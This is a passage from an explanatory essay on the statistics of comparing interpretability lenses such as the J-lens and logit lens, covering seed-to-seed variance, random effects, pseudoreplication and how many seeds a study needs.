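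On the test data for Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens led by 0.22 in those four layers. At layer 62 it led by 0.06, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.13. Because the test entities were new, 0.22 is a fair estimate of the lead in the chosen band, but not in a typical layer, since the rule selected layers where the J-lens was ahead. The test does support the claim that the lead persisted when agents gave in to the majority.

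The result for Gemma is better evidence about the lenses. Gemma's band came from the first rule, which doesn't use the logit lens, and the researchers had predicted no difference. They found a J-lens lead of 0.19, but the comparison without a cutoff showed that this lead depends on counting only the top 100 tokens.

*Silent Dissent* had 15 registered tests across its four models and hypotheses. After the researchers resampled whole entities and applied Holm's correction, 14 remained significant. The exception (adjusted p = 0.06) tested whether Llama agents that gave in also represented the entity behind the majority's answer.

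A separate selection set uses up prompts that could have gone into the test. With thousands of prompts, this hardly matters. With 30, it's probably better to fix the band from earlier work or to use the maximum-statistic test on all 30 prompts.

### Several models

Pooling prompts over models creates the same problem as pooling them over layers. Reading 60 prompts in each of four models gives 240 pairs of ranks, but the sample still has only four models. Suppose the J-lens wins 55 of 60 pairs in one model and 30 of 60 in each of the other three. The pooled count is 145 to 95, and the sign test gives p of about 0.002. One model produced the whole effect, so the small p-value is no evidence that the J-lens would do better in a fifth model.

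Even results from different models may not be fully independent evidence. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a model by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Models from one family often share much of their architecture and training data, so a lens that works well on one will probably work well on the others.

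Trott's own experiment measured attention to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data, with nine pretraining seeds per size. In all four sizes, this behaviour emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve explained 95 percent of the variation in its strength across models and checkpoints. Thirty-six models that agree this closely provide much less evidence about language models in general than 36 unrelated ones would. The responsible attention heads varied more in location, so a finding can carry over between models in some respects but not others.

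In *Silent Dissent*, the J-lens had the higher score in all four models, with leads of 0.79, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.03. A sign test across the four models gives p = 0.125, or p = 0.25 across three families if the two Qwen models count as one. Even these values overstate the evidence, because the rule for two of the bands favoured the J-lens. When the researchers compared ranks without a cutoff, the J-lens's lead remained in Qwen3.5-4B and Llama, disappeared in Qwen3.6-27B and reversed slightly in Gemma. The evidence within some of the models is strong, but it doesn't support a general claim that the J-lens ranks unspoken entities higher.

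Researchers who compare learning algorithms have the same difficulty with data sets. Demšar argues that when the claim is about performance across data sets, the sample size is the number of data sets, not the number of examples in them, and the data sets must be independent. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test over the t-test because it is less affected by a few extreme results and doesn't require normally distributed differences.

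The same method works for lenses, with one average lead per model. But at least six independent models have to favor the same lens before either the sign test or the Wilcoxon test can reach the 0.05 level. With five models, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 for both tests, although Demšar's table of critical values for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant at 0.05. The table is also too lenient for Demšar's own example of 11 wins out of 14, where p = 0.057.

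It would also be a mistake to count only the models where the difference is significant on its own. Demšar imagines one algorithm beating another on each of 1,000 data sets, never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of those wins but is very unlikely to explain all of them. Similarly, small differences in the same direction on six models are stronger evidence than six separate nonsignificant results suggest.

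### Prompts and models as random effects

Psychologists have argued about a version of this problem for decades. In an experiment on reading, a researcher might show 20 words to 40 people and test whether an effect holds across people. A significant result then supports a claim about new people reading the same 20 words. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about language should treat words as a sample too. Words should then be a random effect, so that the analysis allows for the variation a new sample of words would bring. A fixed effect covers only the items in the study.

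In lens studies, prompts correspond to the words and models to the people. These studies usually have the opposite gap, because researchers test over prompts while keeping the models fixed.

Clark's solution combines two tests. F1 is the squared ratio of the effect to its standard error when people are the sample, and F2 is the same quantity when words are the sample. A cautious combined value is:

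`min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2)`

In the earlier example with 100 prompts and four fitted lenses, the lead was 2.2 standard errors in each separate analysis. Both F values are therefore about 5, and min F′ is 2.5, which corresponds to a lead of 1.6 standard errors. Allowing for both sources of variation directly gave 1.7. The min F′ figure is slightly lower because it counts the leftover variation twice.

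Two separate tests can't replace a joint one. Schuurman (2011) presents an experiment with a significant effect over people and a marginally significant one over words, yet the joint test, min F′, gave p = 0.195. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, either test alone can produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. They also found that min F′ is very conservative when words differ little or when people respond similarly to the treatment.

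Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, replied that a separate test over words is unnecessary if the design controls for differences between words. Researchers can match the words in the two conditions, or counterbalance them so that each word appears in both.

A paired lens comparison already does this, since it applies both lenses to every prompt. But pairing doesn't remove variation in the lead from prompt to prompt. One lens may have a large lead on geography prompts and none on arithmetic ones, and the standard error for a claim about new prompts still has to include that variation.

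Clustered standard errors are one way to include it. The researcher subtracts the overall average from every observation, sums the results within each group, squares those sums and adds them together. Taking the square root of this total and then dividing by the number of observations gives the standard error. In the table of six prompts and three layers, the standard error is 0.37 if all 18 cells are treated as independent and 0.51 if they are grouped by prompt. But six groups are too few for a reliable estimate, and with so few the method tends to underestimate the standard error.

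The choice of group determines which claim the test can support. In a study of several models, grouping by prompt accounts for every model reading the same prompts, but it treats the models as fixed. Grouping by model accounts for differences between models, but a study of four models then has only four groups.

A mixed model accounts for variation between models and between prompts at once. It splits up the lead as in the example with four fitted lenses, but with a model effect in place of the seed effect. If the model effect, prompt effect and residual have variances M, P and E, then the average lead over m models and n prompts has variance M/m + P/n + E/(mn). For example, we might have M = 0.09, P = 1 and E = 1.

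| Models | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.15 |

Adding four models reduces the standard error as much as adding 9,900 prompts. With only four models, no number of prompts can bring it below 0.15, because the term M/m stays at 0.0225. In practice, the researcher must also estimate M from four values, so the calculated standard error is very uncertain.

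### Whether a chosen set of models is a sample

Treating the models as random makes sense when the conclusion is about language models in general. Leaving out the model effect limits the claim to the models in the study, which readers may not notice, and the variation between models is still there. *Statistical models*, a guide to choosing a statistical analysis, notes that each simplification of a statistical model changes what its conclusions cover. The leads in *Silent Dissent* range from 0.03 to 0.79, which shows how much variation the analysis could leave out.

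However, researchers don't sample language models at random. They pick models that have open weights, run on their hardware or already have a fitted lens. Trott points out that the field can't yet say what a representative sample would be, because it hasn't clearly defined the population. A mixed-effects model will still produce an interval for "new models", but that interval is valid only if new models resemble those in the study, and the next generation may not. If the researcher only wants to know which lens to use on four particular models, it is correct to treat those models as fixed effects.

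The fixed approach is better for most lens studies, which cover a handful of models, as long as the conclusion names the models. The study should report the lead and its interval separately for each model, and choose models that differ in family, size and training. If such different models agree, there is some reason to expect the same result in another model, but that expectation depends on a judgement about how similar the models are, not on a p-value. A test over families would start to be informative with a dozen or more unrelated families. Using pretraining seeds of one architecture avoids much of the difficulty because the population is clear, although the claim then covers only that architecture and its training data.

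## How much results change from seed to seed

Most lens studies use only one value for each seed. Other studies have measured how much results vary between seeds, but they don't all measure the same kind of variation. Some results are about a readout's content, which is stable if a new seed leaves roughly the same tokens at the top, and others are about the ranking of two lenses, which is stable if the same lens still does better.

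A readout can change a lot between fits without changing which lens wins a comparison, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a target has rank 4 under one fit of the J-lens, rank 40 under another and rank 900 under the logit lens. The J-lens's readout changed a lot between fits, but it beat the logit lens both times. If the three ranks were 10, 12 and 11, the J-lens's readout would hardly have changed, but it would have beaten the logit lens only under the first fit.

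Nearly all the measurements concern content. The main exception is Anthropic's test of how many texts the J-lens needs, which compared the J-lens with the other two lenses across a wide range of sample sizes.

### The fitting corpus

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues fitted J-lenses for Sonnet 4.5 on between 1 and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They scored each lens on how well it found unspoken intermediates, and on how much the model's output changed when they removed the lens's directions from the activations. The J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 sequences, and more data improved it only modestly.

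Gurnee and colleagues label the error bars in their plots as standard errors but don't say what varied. If the test prompts varied, the bars show how much the scores would change with new test prompts. Measuring how much the scores would change with ten new fitting sequences requires repeating the fit on different sets of ten.

The sweep is still fairly good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the particular sample. The random error in an average usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a J fitted on 10 sequences has about ten times the error of one fitted on 1,000. If the J-lens ranks ahead even when fitted on 10 sequences, a fresh sample of 1,000 is unlikely to reverse the average result.

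This argument is weaker in two situations. A few prompts with unusually large Jacobians can dominate an average, so the error may shrink more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. Also, the J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the six prompt sets (multi-step questions and associations), so a smaller change could reverse the result there.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted four J-lenses for the open model Ministral-3-8B, two on English web texts and two on Chinese web texts, each on a separate set of 100 texts. To compare the content of the readouts directly, they applied all four lenses to the same activations from 80 prompts and counted how often two lenses ranked different tokens first.

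| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two English fits | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese fits | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |

The first two rows show that a new fitting seed has a small effect. But each language has only one pair of fits, so these rows don't show how much the disagreement varies from pair to pair. The last two rows show the effect of a different kind of corpus, which changing the seed would not reveal.

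The language effect persists with more data. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts with 100 texts each and on 54 to 79 percent with 300. English and German lenses also disagreed often, so differences in script don't fully explain the effect.

On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English ranked "London" first, while the lens fitted on Chinese ranked the Chinese word for London first. He et al. warn that a readout's language is therefore poor evidence of the language a model reasons in.

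The language of the fitting texts could also affect a comparison of lenses. If a researcher accepts only the English word as the target, a J-lens fitted on Chinese texts will get a worse rank for a concept it has detected, and might score below the logit lens for that reason alone. He et al. didn't score the lenses against targets, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Accepting translations of the target would reduce the problem.

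In many cases, the two lenses seem to reflect the same concept. He and colleagues broke each token's unembedding row into a sum of learned directions that many tokens share, then identified the direction that contributed most to each lens's top token. When the English and Chinese lenses' top tokens differed, this direction was still the same in 44 percent of cases on Qwen and about 60 percent on Ministral.

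An English J-lens and an English ridge lens, a relative of the tuned lens, gave different top tokens on 49 to 92 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. Changing the language of the fitting texts altered the readout about as often as changing the method did.

In *JLD* (2026), a lens's content changes while its performance barely changes. The paper fits a Jacobian lens to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, and keeps a limited set of directions from it. Fits on 50 images had an overlap of 0.935 to 0.963 with a fit on 100 images, where 1 means that both fits keep the same set. The correlation used to score the method changed by at most 0.0004. The overlap is somewhat inflated because each set of 50 images was half of the 100.

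*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a similar number for a language model. Lenses fitted on two separate sets of 25 texts had a cosine similarity of 0.987, where 1 means the same direction. But high similarities between J-lenses can be misleading. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so every J contains something close to the identity matrix, whatever the model has learned. The lens for a model with random weights had a similarity of 0.509 to the lens for the fully trained model, and subtracting the identity part lowered this to 0.008. It isn't clear whether the 0.987 was calculated after the same subtraction.

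Computing time may be one reason researchers rarely refit a lens. Fitting one on 100 texts for Qwen3.5-9B took He and colleagues about 11 GPU-hours, and they estimate about 110 for the usual 1,000. But J is an average over texts, so a researcher can fit ten lenses on separate batches of 100, see how much the target's rank varies among them, and then average the ten matrices to get exactly the J that all 1,000 texts would have given. This takes almost no more computation than a single fit on all 1,000.

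### The pretraining seed

A new pretraining seed produces a different model, so even the logit lens will give different readouts. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on each of nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ only in this seed. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them.

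In the middle layers, at least 99 percent of the features in one copy had a reasonably close match in another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. But from the third layer onward, an autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the other copies' activations worse than a constant guess of the average activation would have. After McCann rotated another copy's activations with a rotation fitted on a single batch of text, the autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of their variance.

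McCann concludes that the copies compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The success of the rotation supports this, but the close feature matches are hard to reconcile with it. Under a random rotation, a feature's best match among about 4,000 others should have a cosine of roughly 0.16. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions, many of which hardly moved, in which case the matches would reveal little about the models.

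The rotation doesn't fully explain the differences between copies. Even after the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies was only 0.25 to 0.44.

For lenses, failed transfer matters less than it might seem. Suppose that the second copy really is the first with every vector rotated by a matrix R. Its activation is R h, its unembedding is W_U Rᵀ, and a J-lens fitted on it has the matrix R J Rᵀ. If norm only rescales a vector's length, the readout is:

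`W_U Rᵀ norm(R J Rᵀ R h) = W_U norm(J h)`

The rotation cancels, so the refitted J-lens gives the same list as before. The same is true of the logit lens, which is the J-lens with J set to the identity.

In the earlier two-number example, the logit lens gave "the" a score of 1, "eight" 0.96 and "spider" 0.2. Turning every vector by 90 degrees changes h from (1, 0.2) to (−0.2, 1), and changes the three tokens' rows to (0, 1), (−0.8, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The scores stay the same. But if a researcher reads the turned h with the first copy's rows, the scores become −0.2, 0.64 and 1, which reverses the order of the tokens.

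A researcher should therefore not reuse a lens fitted on one pretraining seed's model on another's, but can fit a lens on each seed's model and compare the results. In this idealised case, the same readout would perform best on every seed.

A real pair of models could still behave differently. If the rotation varies from layer to layer, the refitted J-lens corrects for it and the logit lens doesn't, so the gap between the two lenses could depend on the seed. McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point in the network. Those rotations fit well, but that doesn't show that a single rotation would work at every point.

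The middle layers may vary the most from seed to seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for most configurations and five for models the size of GPT-2 small. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. For each head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each copy trained with a different seed, then averaged the similarities.

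In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Taking the best match raises these numbers, since even unrelated heads sometimes look alike. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually 40 to 80 percent of the way through, which overlaps with the range where the J-lens is most informative on Sonnet 4.5. The largest of these models had only 124 million parameters, though, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

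Lenses read the residual stream rather than attention heads directly. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream is much more stable across seeds than the heads. Their similarity measure for the residual stream ignores rotations, so this finding agrees with McCann's results. That measure is also more relevant for lenses that a researcher refits on each copy.

The layer where a computation happens can change too. The previous-token heads that Trott studied tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4 of Pythia-14M, depending on the seed. Researchers who read only layer 3 could find a concept in some copies and miss it in others, even if both lenses work equally well in all of them. Reading several adjacent layers makes this less likely.

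None of these three studies tested a logit lens or a J-lens. The lens comparisons in earlier sections didn't vary the pretraining seed, and it's unclear whether anyone has published one that does. Such a comparison could be run on the Pythia copies, which are public.

### The fine-tuning seed

At least one paper has used a lens to measure seed-to-seed variation in fine-tuning directly. *The Model Organism Lottery* describes 61 small models that its researchers trained to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often.

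The test for the quirk applied a lens to the difference between a quirky model's activations and its ancestor's. The score was the total probability of quirk-related tokens among the lens's top 100, at whichever of three layers scored highest. Scores varied widely between training methods for both the logit lens and the J-lens, and the method that made one quirk easiest to find often wasn't the one that made another easiest to find.

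The seed had a much smaller effect. The researchers retrained the cake-baking models with two new orderings of the data, giving three runs per training method. The logit lens's scores hardly changed in almost all cases, but the researchers didn't report the J-lens's scores for these runs. The cake-baking quirk was also hard to find with any technique, so its scores were always low and had little room to vary. This is some evidence that the training method matters more than the fine-tuning seed, but it covers only one quirk and one lens.

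The choice of layer complicates any comparison of the two lenses in this data. One of the three layers was the last, so the lenses tied by construction whenever both scored best there. The researchers say this partly explains why the lenses scored similarly.

Other outcomes can vary far more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned large models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes. They then trained one version of a Qwen model three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured from single runs.

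They describe this variation as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, the uncertainty from having drawn these 1,000 questions and not others. The range across seeds is 2.3 times 3.4, but a range isn't comparable to a margin of error. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, 2.5 times the standard error, so the variance between seeds was more than six times the sampling variance.

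With three runs, none of these ratios is precise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95 percent interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation between seeds. That interval also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but two of their runs were nearly identical and one was much worse. In the worst run, the model did not answer in the requested format on 41 percent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 percent in the others, so formatting may explain part of the lower score.

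Other properties barely changed in the same three runs. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning was between 132 and 152 words. The length is better evidence of stability, because the share of Greek was near its maximum and had little room to vary. This study didn't use lenses, so its 4.4 points can't be used to estimate how much a lens's scores vary between seeds. It does show that the same runs can be stable on one measure and unstable on another, so researchers need to measure seed variation on the outcome they plan to report.

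### The step

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) tracked the diffusion model LLaDA-8B through 32 denoising steps on partly masked Wikipedia text, using three seeds. Lu used linear probes instead of lenses. The probes are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of a masked token from the activation at its position. The number of distinct tokens to predict differed between runs, so the seeds apparently changed the text or the masks as well as the denoising.

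| Property | Accuracy at first step | Accuracy at last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% (SD 3.1) | 60.2% (SD 3.8) |
| Broad category, such as number or name | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% (SD 2.1) | 15.5% (SD 0.7) |

The standard deviations are between seeds. The exact-token probe was far behind the other two at every step in every seed, so this part of the ranking was stable even though accuracies moved by several points. The large gap isn't surprising, though, because the exact-token probe had to choose among about 3,400 tokens, and a third of the test positions had a token that never appeared in its training data.

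The average scores of the other two probes differ by 2.1 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the part-of-speech probe. The averages don't show whether the same probe was ahead in all three runs.

Part-of-speech accuracy rose by 2.3 points from the first step to the last. This change is also smaller than the variation between seeds, though accuracy could still have risen in every run.

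The model's predictions also settle at different steps for different kinds of token. Lu recorded the step after which the prediction for a position no longer changed. The average was 3.4 for numbers, 4.1 for nouns and 4.9 for function words such as "the". For numbers, the average varied little between the three seeds, from 3.2 to 3.6. The result of comparing two lenses at an early step may therefore depend on which kinds of word the targets are.

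The model was most sensitive to interference in the middle of denoising. Lu masked a fifth of the tokens again at a given step and let the model continue. This lowered final accuracy by about 1 point at the first step and by 10 to 11 points at the worst step, which was between steps 15 and 18 in all three runs. This suggests that a result from one denoising step may not hold at another, even when it holds across seeds.

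When comparing training checkpoints, the distance between them matters. McCann tested an autoencoder on one Pythia copy at training steps 3,000 and 143,000. It explained 91 percent of the variance at the checkpoint it was trained on, but did worse than a constant guess at the other. A rotation brought it back to only 73 percent, so the model had changed by more than a rotation.

When checkpoints are closer together, the change can be hard to separate from fitting noise. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which covers 24 checkpoints, reports a similarity of 0.9735 between lenses 1,814 steps apart near the end of a training stage, and 0.987 between two lenses fitted on different texts at a single checkpoint. The maintainer advises against interpreting drift smaller than these differences.

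These lenses can't show whether the J-lens's lead over the logit lens changes during training. The collection includes full matrices only for the final model. For each checkpoint, it stores the effect of J on 32 random directions at one layer, which is enough to measure drift but not to rank vocabulary tokens. Testing this would require fitting complete lenses at several checkpoints and scoring both methods on the same prompts.

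## What one seed and one step can establish

Many lens comparisons use hundreds or thousands of prompts but only one model, one fitted J-lens and one step. With so many prompts, the average lead looks precise, but that precision applies only to new prompts read with the same model, fit and step. The uncertainty about what another seed would give can be much larger.

### Uncertainty that more prompts don't reduce

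Suppose a researcher compares two lenses on P prompts under each of S seeds, and records the paired log-rank difference for every prompt and seed. As in the earlier example with four fitted lenses, each difference is the sum of four parts:

`difference = overall effect + seed effect + prompt effect + remainder`

The overall effect is the average lead across all the seeds and prompts the study could have drawn. The other three parts average zero and are assumed to be independent.

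The P differences recorded under one seed all contain the same seed effect. The average over all S × P differences therefore contains an average of only S seed effects, and its variance is the seed variance divided by S. By the same reasoning, the prompt effects contribute their variance divided by P, and the remainders contribute theirs divided by S × P. Variances of independent parts add, so:

`variance of the average = seed variance/S + prompt variance/P + remainder variance/(S × P)`

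Suppose the overall effect is 0.3 on the log10 scale, which means ranks about twice as good, and the standard deviations are 0.2 for seeds, 0.5 for prompts and 0.5 for the remainder. With one seed and 1,000 prompts, the variance of the estimated effect is 0.04 + 0.00025 + 0.00025, and the standard error is 0.20.

A researcher with one seed can't estimate the first of those terms, because the seed effect is the same in all 1,000 differences and shifts their average without adding to their spread. The spread alone gives a standard error of √(0.5/1,000), or 0.022, which is about a ninth of the standard error needed for a claim about new seeds. A lead of 0.3 is therefore only 1.5 standard errors when the seed effect is included, though it appears to be 13 when calculated from the spread alone.

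Even if the two lenses did not differ overall, a test over the 1,000 prompts would find a significant difference under about 83 percent of seeds. Nearly all of those differences would be real for their own seed, but half would favour one lens and half the other.

With the same number of readings, it is much better to use more seeds:

| Seeds × prompts | Standard error | Lead of 0.3, in standard errors |
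|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 5 × 200 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| 20 × 50 | 0.09 | 3.5 |

Bouthillier and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of correlation. Results that share a fixed source of randomness are correlated, and the average of k results, each with variance V and pairwise correlation ρ, has variance V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k. As k grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρV. In the example, V is 0.54 and ρ is 0.04/0.54, so the average's variance can't fall below 0.04.

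This also applies to a study that varies one kind of seed and fixes the rest. Bouthillier and colleagues repeatedly trained models with new initial weights while keeping the tuned settings and the data split the same. Even on the task where this worked best, the average of 100 runs was only about as precise as the average of two runs in which everything varied. A study with ten fitting seeds on one model likewise has only one pretraining seed.

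Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed animal experiments in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. Siblings share a treated parent, so they don't count as separate tests of the treatment. Of the studies surveyed, 22 percent replicated the right unit and 46 percent had inflated sample sizes. In a lens study, the fit corresponds to the parent and the prompts to the offspring.

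### One step

A step effect works the same way. If a researcher takes every readout at a single step, such as one checkpoint, one generated token or one denoising pass, any effect specific to that step enters every difference and stays in the average. More prompts don't remove it, and neither do more seeds read at the same step.

Whether one step is enough depends on the claim. Researchers usually choose the step on purpose, and a reader who only cares about the finished model needs only the final checkpoint. A claim about how the lenses compare during training needs several checkpoints, far enough apart to differ.

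Even the final checkpoint is slightly arbitrary, since training could have stopped a little earlier. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that one model's accuracy on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints.

Many steps from one run can't replace many seeds, because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) trained one model per condition to save computation, then ran an exploratory t-test over the training steps. It warns that successive steps aren't independent observations and calls for at least five seeds. Mao and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each seed's results over the checkpoints in each phase of training, then comparing the seeds. They limit the result to the checkpoints they studied.

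### What one seed supports

A single seed is enough for some claims and useless for others.

| Claim | Is one seed enough? | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens did better in this model, with this fit | Yes | Independent prompts, targets fixed in advance, correct code |
| It is false that the logit lens always does better | Yes | The above, and a case that the universal claim really covers |
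| The J-lens does better under most seeds | No | Several seeds, drawn independently |
| The J-lens does better whatever the seed, corpus or model | No | Variation in each of the things named |

The first claim is about a particular object, so the seed effect is part of the quantity being estimated rather than a source of error. The narrow standard error of 0.022 in the worked example is therefore the right one for this claim.

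One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but the critic has to show that it is a counterexample. If the claim is that properly fitted J-lenses beat the logit lens on unspoken intermediates in every model, a loss on next-token targets is irrelevant. A loss on intermediates could come from a coding error or an unusually bad fit. Even if the loss in one model is genuine, the J-lens may still usually win.

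Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with monkeys, since most studies use two or three. *Would you agree if N is three?* (Psarou, Katsanevaki et al., 2025) defines the typicality of an effect as the share of the population that has it. Finding the effect in one animal is evidence against a typicality of zero, but it can't show that the typicality is above one half, however many measurements researchers make on that animal.

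Robustness is a stronger claim than typicality because it covers changes other than the seed. A finding can be robust in some respects but not others. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how the small model Pythia-14M learns to use context to interpret ambiguous words. This ability developed in a very similar way across pretraining seeds, but the layer with the most important attention heads varied. A researcher with one seed could have reported both results without knowing that only the first would recur in other seeds. Trott therefore asks which aspects of a finding should generalise, instead of treating the finding as a whole.

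### When a gap is too large to be seed noise

Showing that a gap is too large for seed noise to explain requires an estimate of the seed variance, which one seed can't provide. Researchers with one seed often argue that their gap is large enough, but a gap of many standard errors over prompts doesn't support this, because those standard errors don't include seed variance.

*The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (Larson, 2026) shows how misleading one run can be. Larson trained GPT-2 small to reason through matrices of hidden numbers instead of written steps. With one seed, the model scored 2.86 percentage points below the average for ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over three seeds, the deficit was 0.78 points, or one question on a test of 128.

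The three runs had similar accuracy, from 78.9 to 82.8 percent, but one run's matrix spread its information over the equivalent of about 4 independent directions, and the others over about 12 and 13. A researcher who had only the run with about 4 could have confirmed that number on thousands of questions and wrongly concluded that training favours compact matrices.

The argument can be sound if the researcher uses a seed variance estimated in similar work. That work has to vary the same kind of seed and measure the same outcome, preferably the paired difference between the same two lenses.

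The borrowed figure must also come from enough seeds. Suppose its seeds vary as much as the new study's, seed effects follow a bell curve and prompt noise is negligible. The gap divided by the borrowed standard deviation then follows a t distribution, and the gap must exceed these values to reach p < 0.05:

| Seeds behind the borrowed figure | Gap needed, in borrowed standard deviations | Gap needed if that figure is 0.2 |
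|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.41 |

The lead of 0.3 fails in every row. A lead of 3, such as rank 5 against rank 5,000, would pass easily. Seed noise could explain a lead that large only if the seed standard deviation were above 1.5, meaning that changing the seed typically moved the lead by a factor of more than 30. That is hard to believe, because the J-lens still beat its rivals when Anthropic fitted it on only 10 sequences.

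The variation between checkpoints of a single training run may indicate how much results vary between seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also varied more between the last checkpoints of one run, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. They therefore use checkpoint noise as their general measure of noise. But the correlation could be this high even if seed noise were three times as large as checkpoint noise on every benchmark. A researcher would need runs with different seeds to find that ratio, and nobody appears to have measured it for lens ranks.

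Noise estimates are themselves noisy. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model appears to gain new abilities without further training. They evaluated an unchanged model twice and counted problems that went from no correct answers to at least two in 128 attempts. The first comparison found none among 25 problems, but the rate over 110 such comparisons was 5.8 percent. Even estimates from four evaluations ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 percent.

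Without an estimate of the variance between seeds, judging the gap between two methods by a fixed threshold works badly. Bouthillier and colleagues simulated running each method once and declaring a winner if the gap was at least as large as a typical published improvement. This procedure produced false positives about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of real improvements.

### What a few seeds add

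If one lens wins under every seed, the result puts a lower limit on its win probability. With win probability w, the chance of n wins out of n is wⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the w at which this chance is 5 percent:

`lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)`

The next table gives this bound and two measures of how precisely a few seeds can estimate the size of the lead. The first is the half-width of a 95 percent t interval for the average lead, as a multiple of the observed standard deviation between seeds. The second is the range of factors by which the true standard deviation could differ from the observed one.

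| Seeds | Lower bound if all agree | Half-width of the t interval | Factors for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.22 | 9.0 | 0.4 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

A lens that wins under all three seeds tested could still lose under most seeds. It takes at least five unanimous seeds to support the claim that the lens wins under most seeds, and 29 to support the claim that it wins under at least 90% of them. These numbers assume a significance level of 0.05 and that the researcher named the expected winner in advance. If the researcher didn't, the level becomes 0.025, and the lower bound on the share of seeds won drops to 48% for five unanimous seeds.

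*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a study of droplet shapes, trained every model with three seeds and calls a difference significant only if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. This threshold is looser than the usual 0.05 level, because with three seeds per model a difference exactly at the threshold has p = 0.07. The paper also notes that three seeds can rule out a large effect but cannot show that there is no effect. Only a very large effect can be ruled out, because even an observed difference of zero is consistent with a true difference of 2.3 standard deviations.

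A null result from a few seeds is weak evidence for the same reason. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new method with several baselines using five seeds and found no significant difference in one noisy environment. With fifteen seeds, the new method beat every baseline with p < 0.002. A simulation estimated the power to detect a 1.5-fold increase in baseline scores as 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. These estimates are rough because the simulation resampled the same five results per method, but the low power at five seeds is enough to explain the first result.

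To choose the number of seeds, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot with about ten. The pilot gives s, the standard deviation of the paired difference between seeds, and the researcher decides on Δ, the smallest difference that would matter. For 80 percent power at the 0.05 level, a common approximation is:

`seeds needed = 7.85 × (s/Δ)²`

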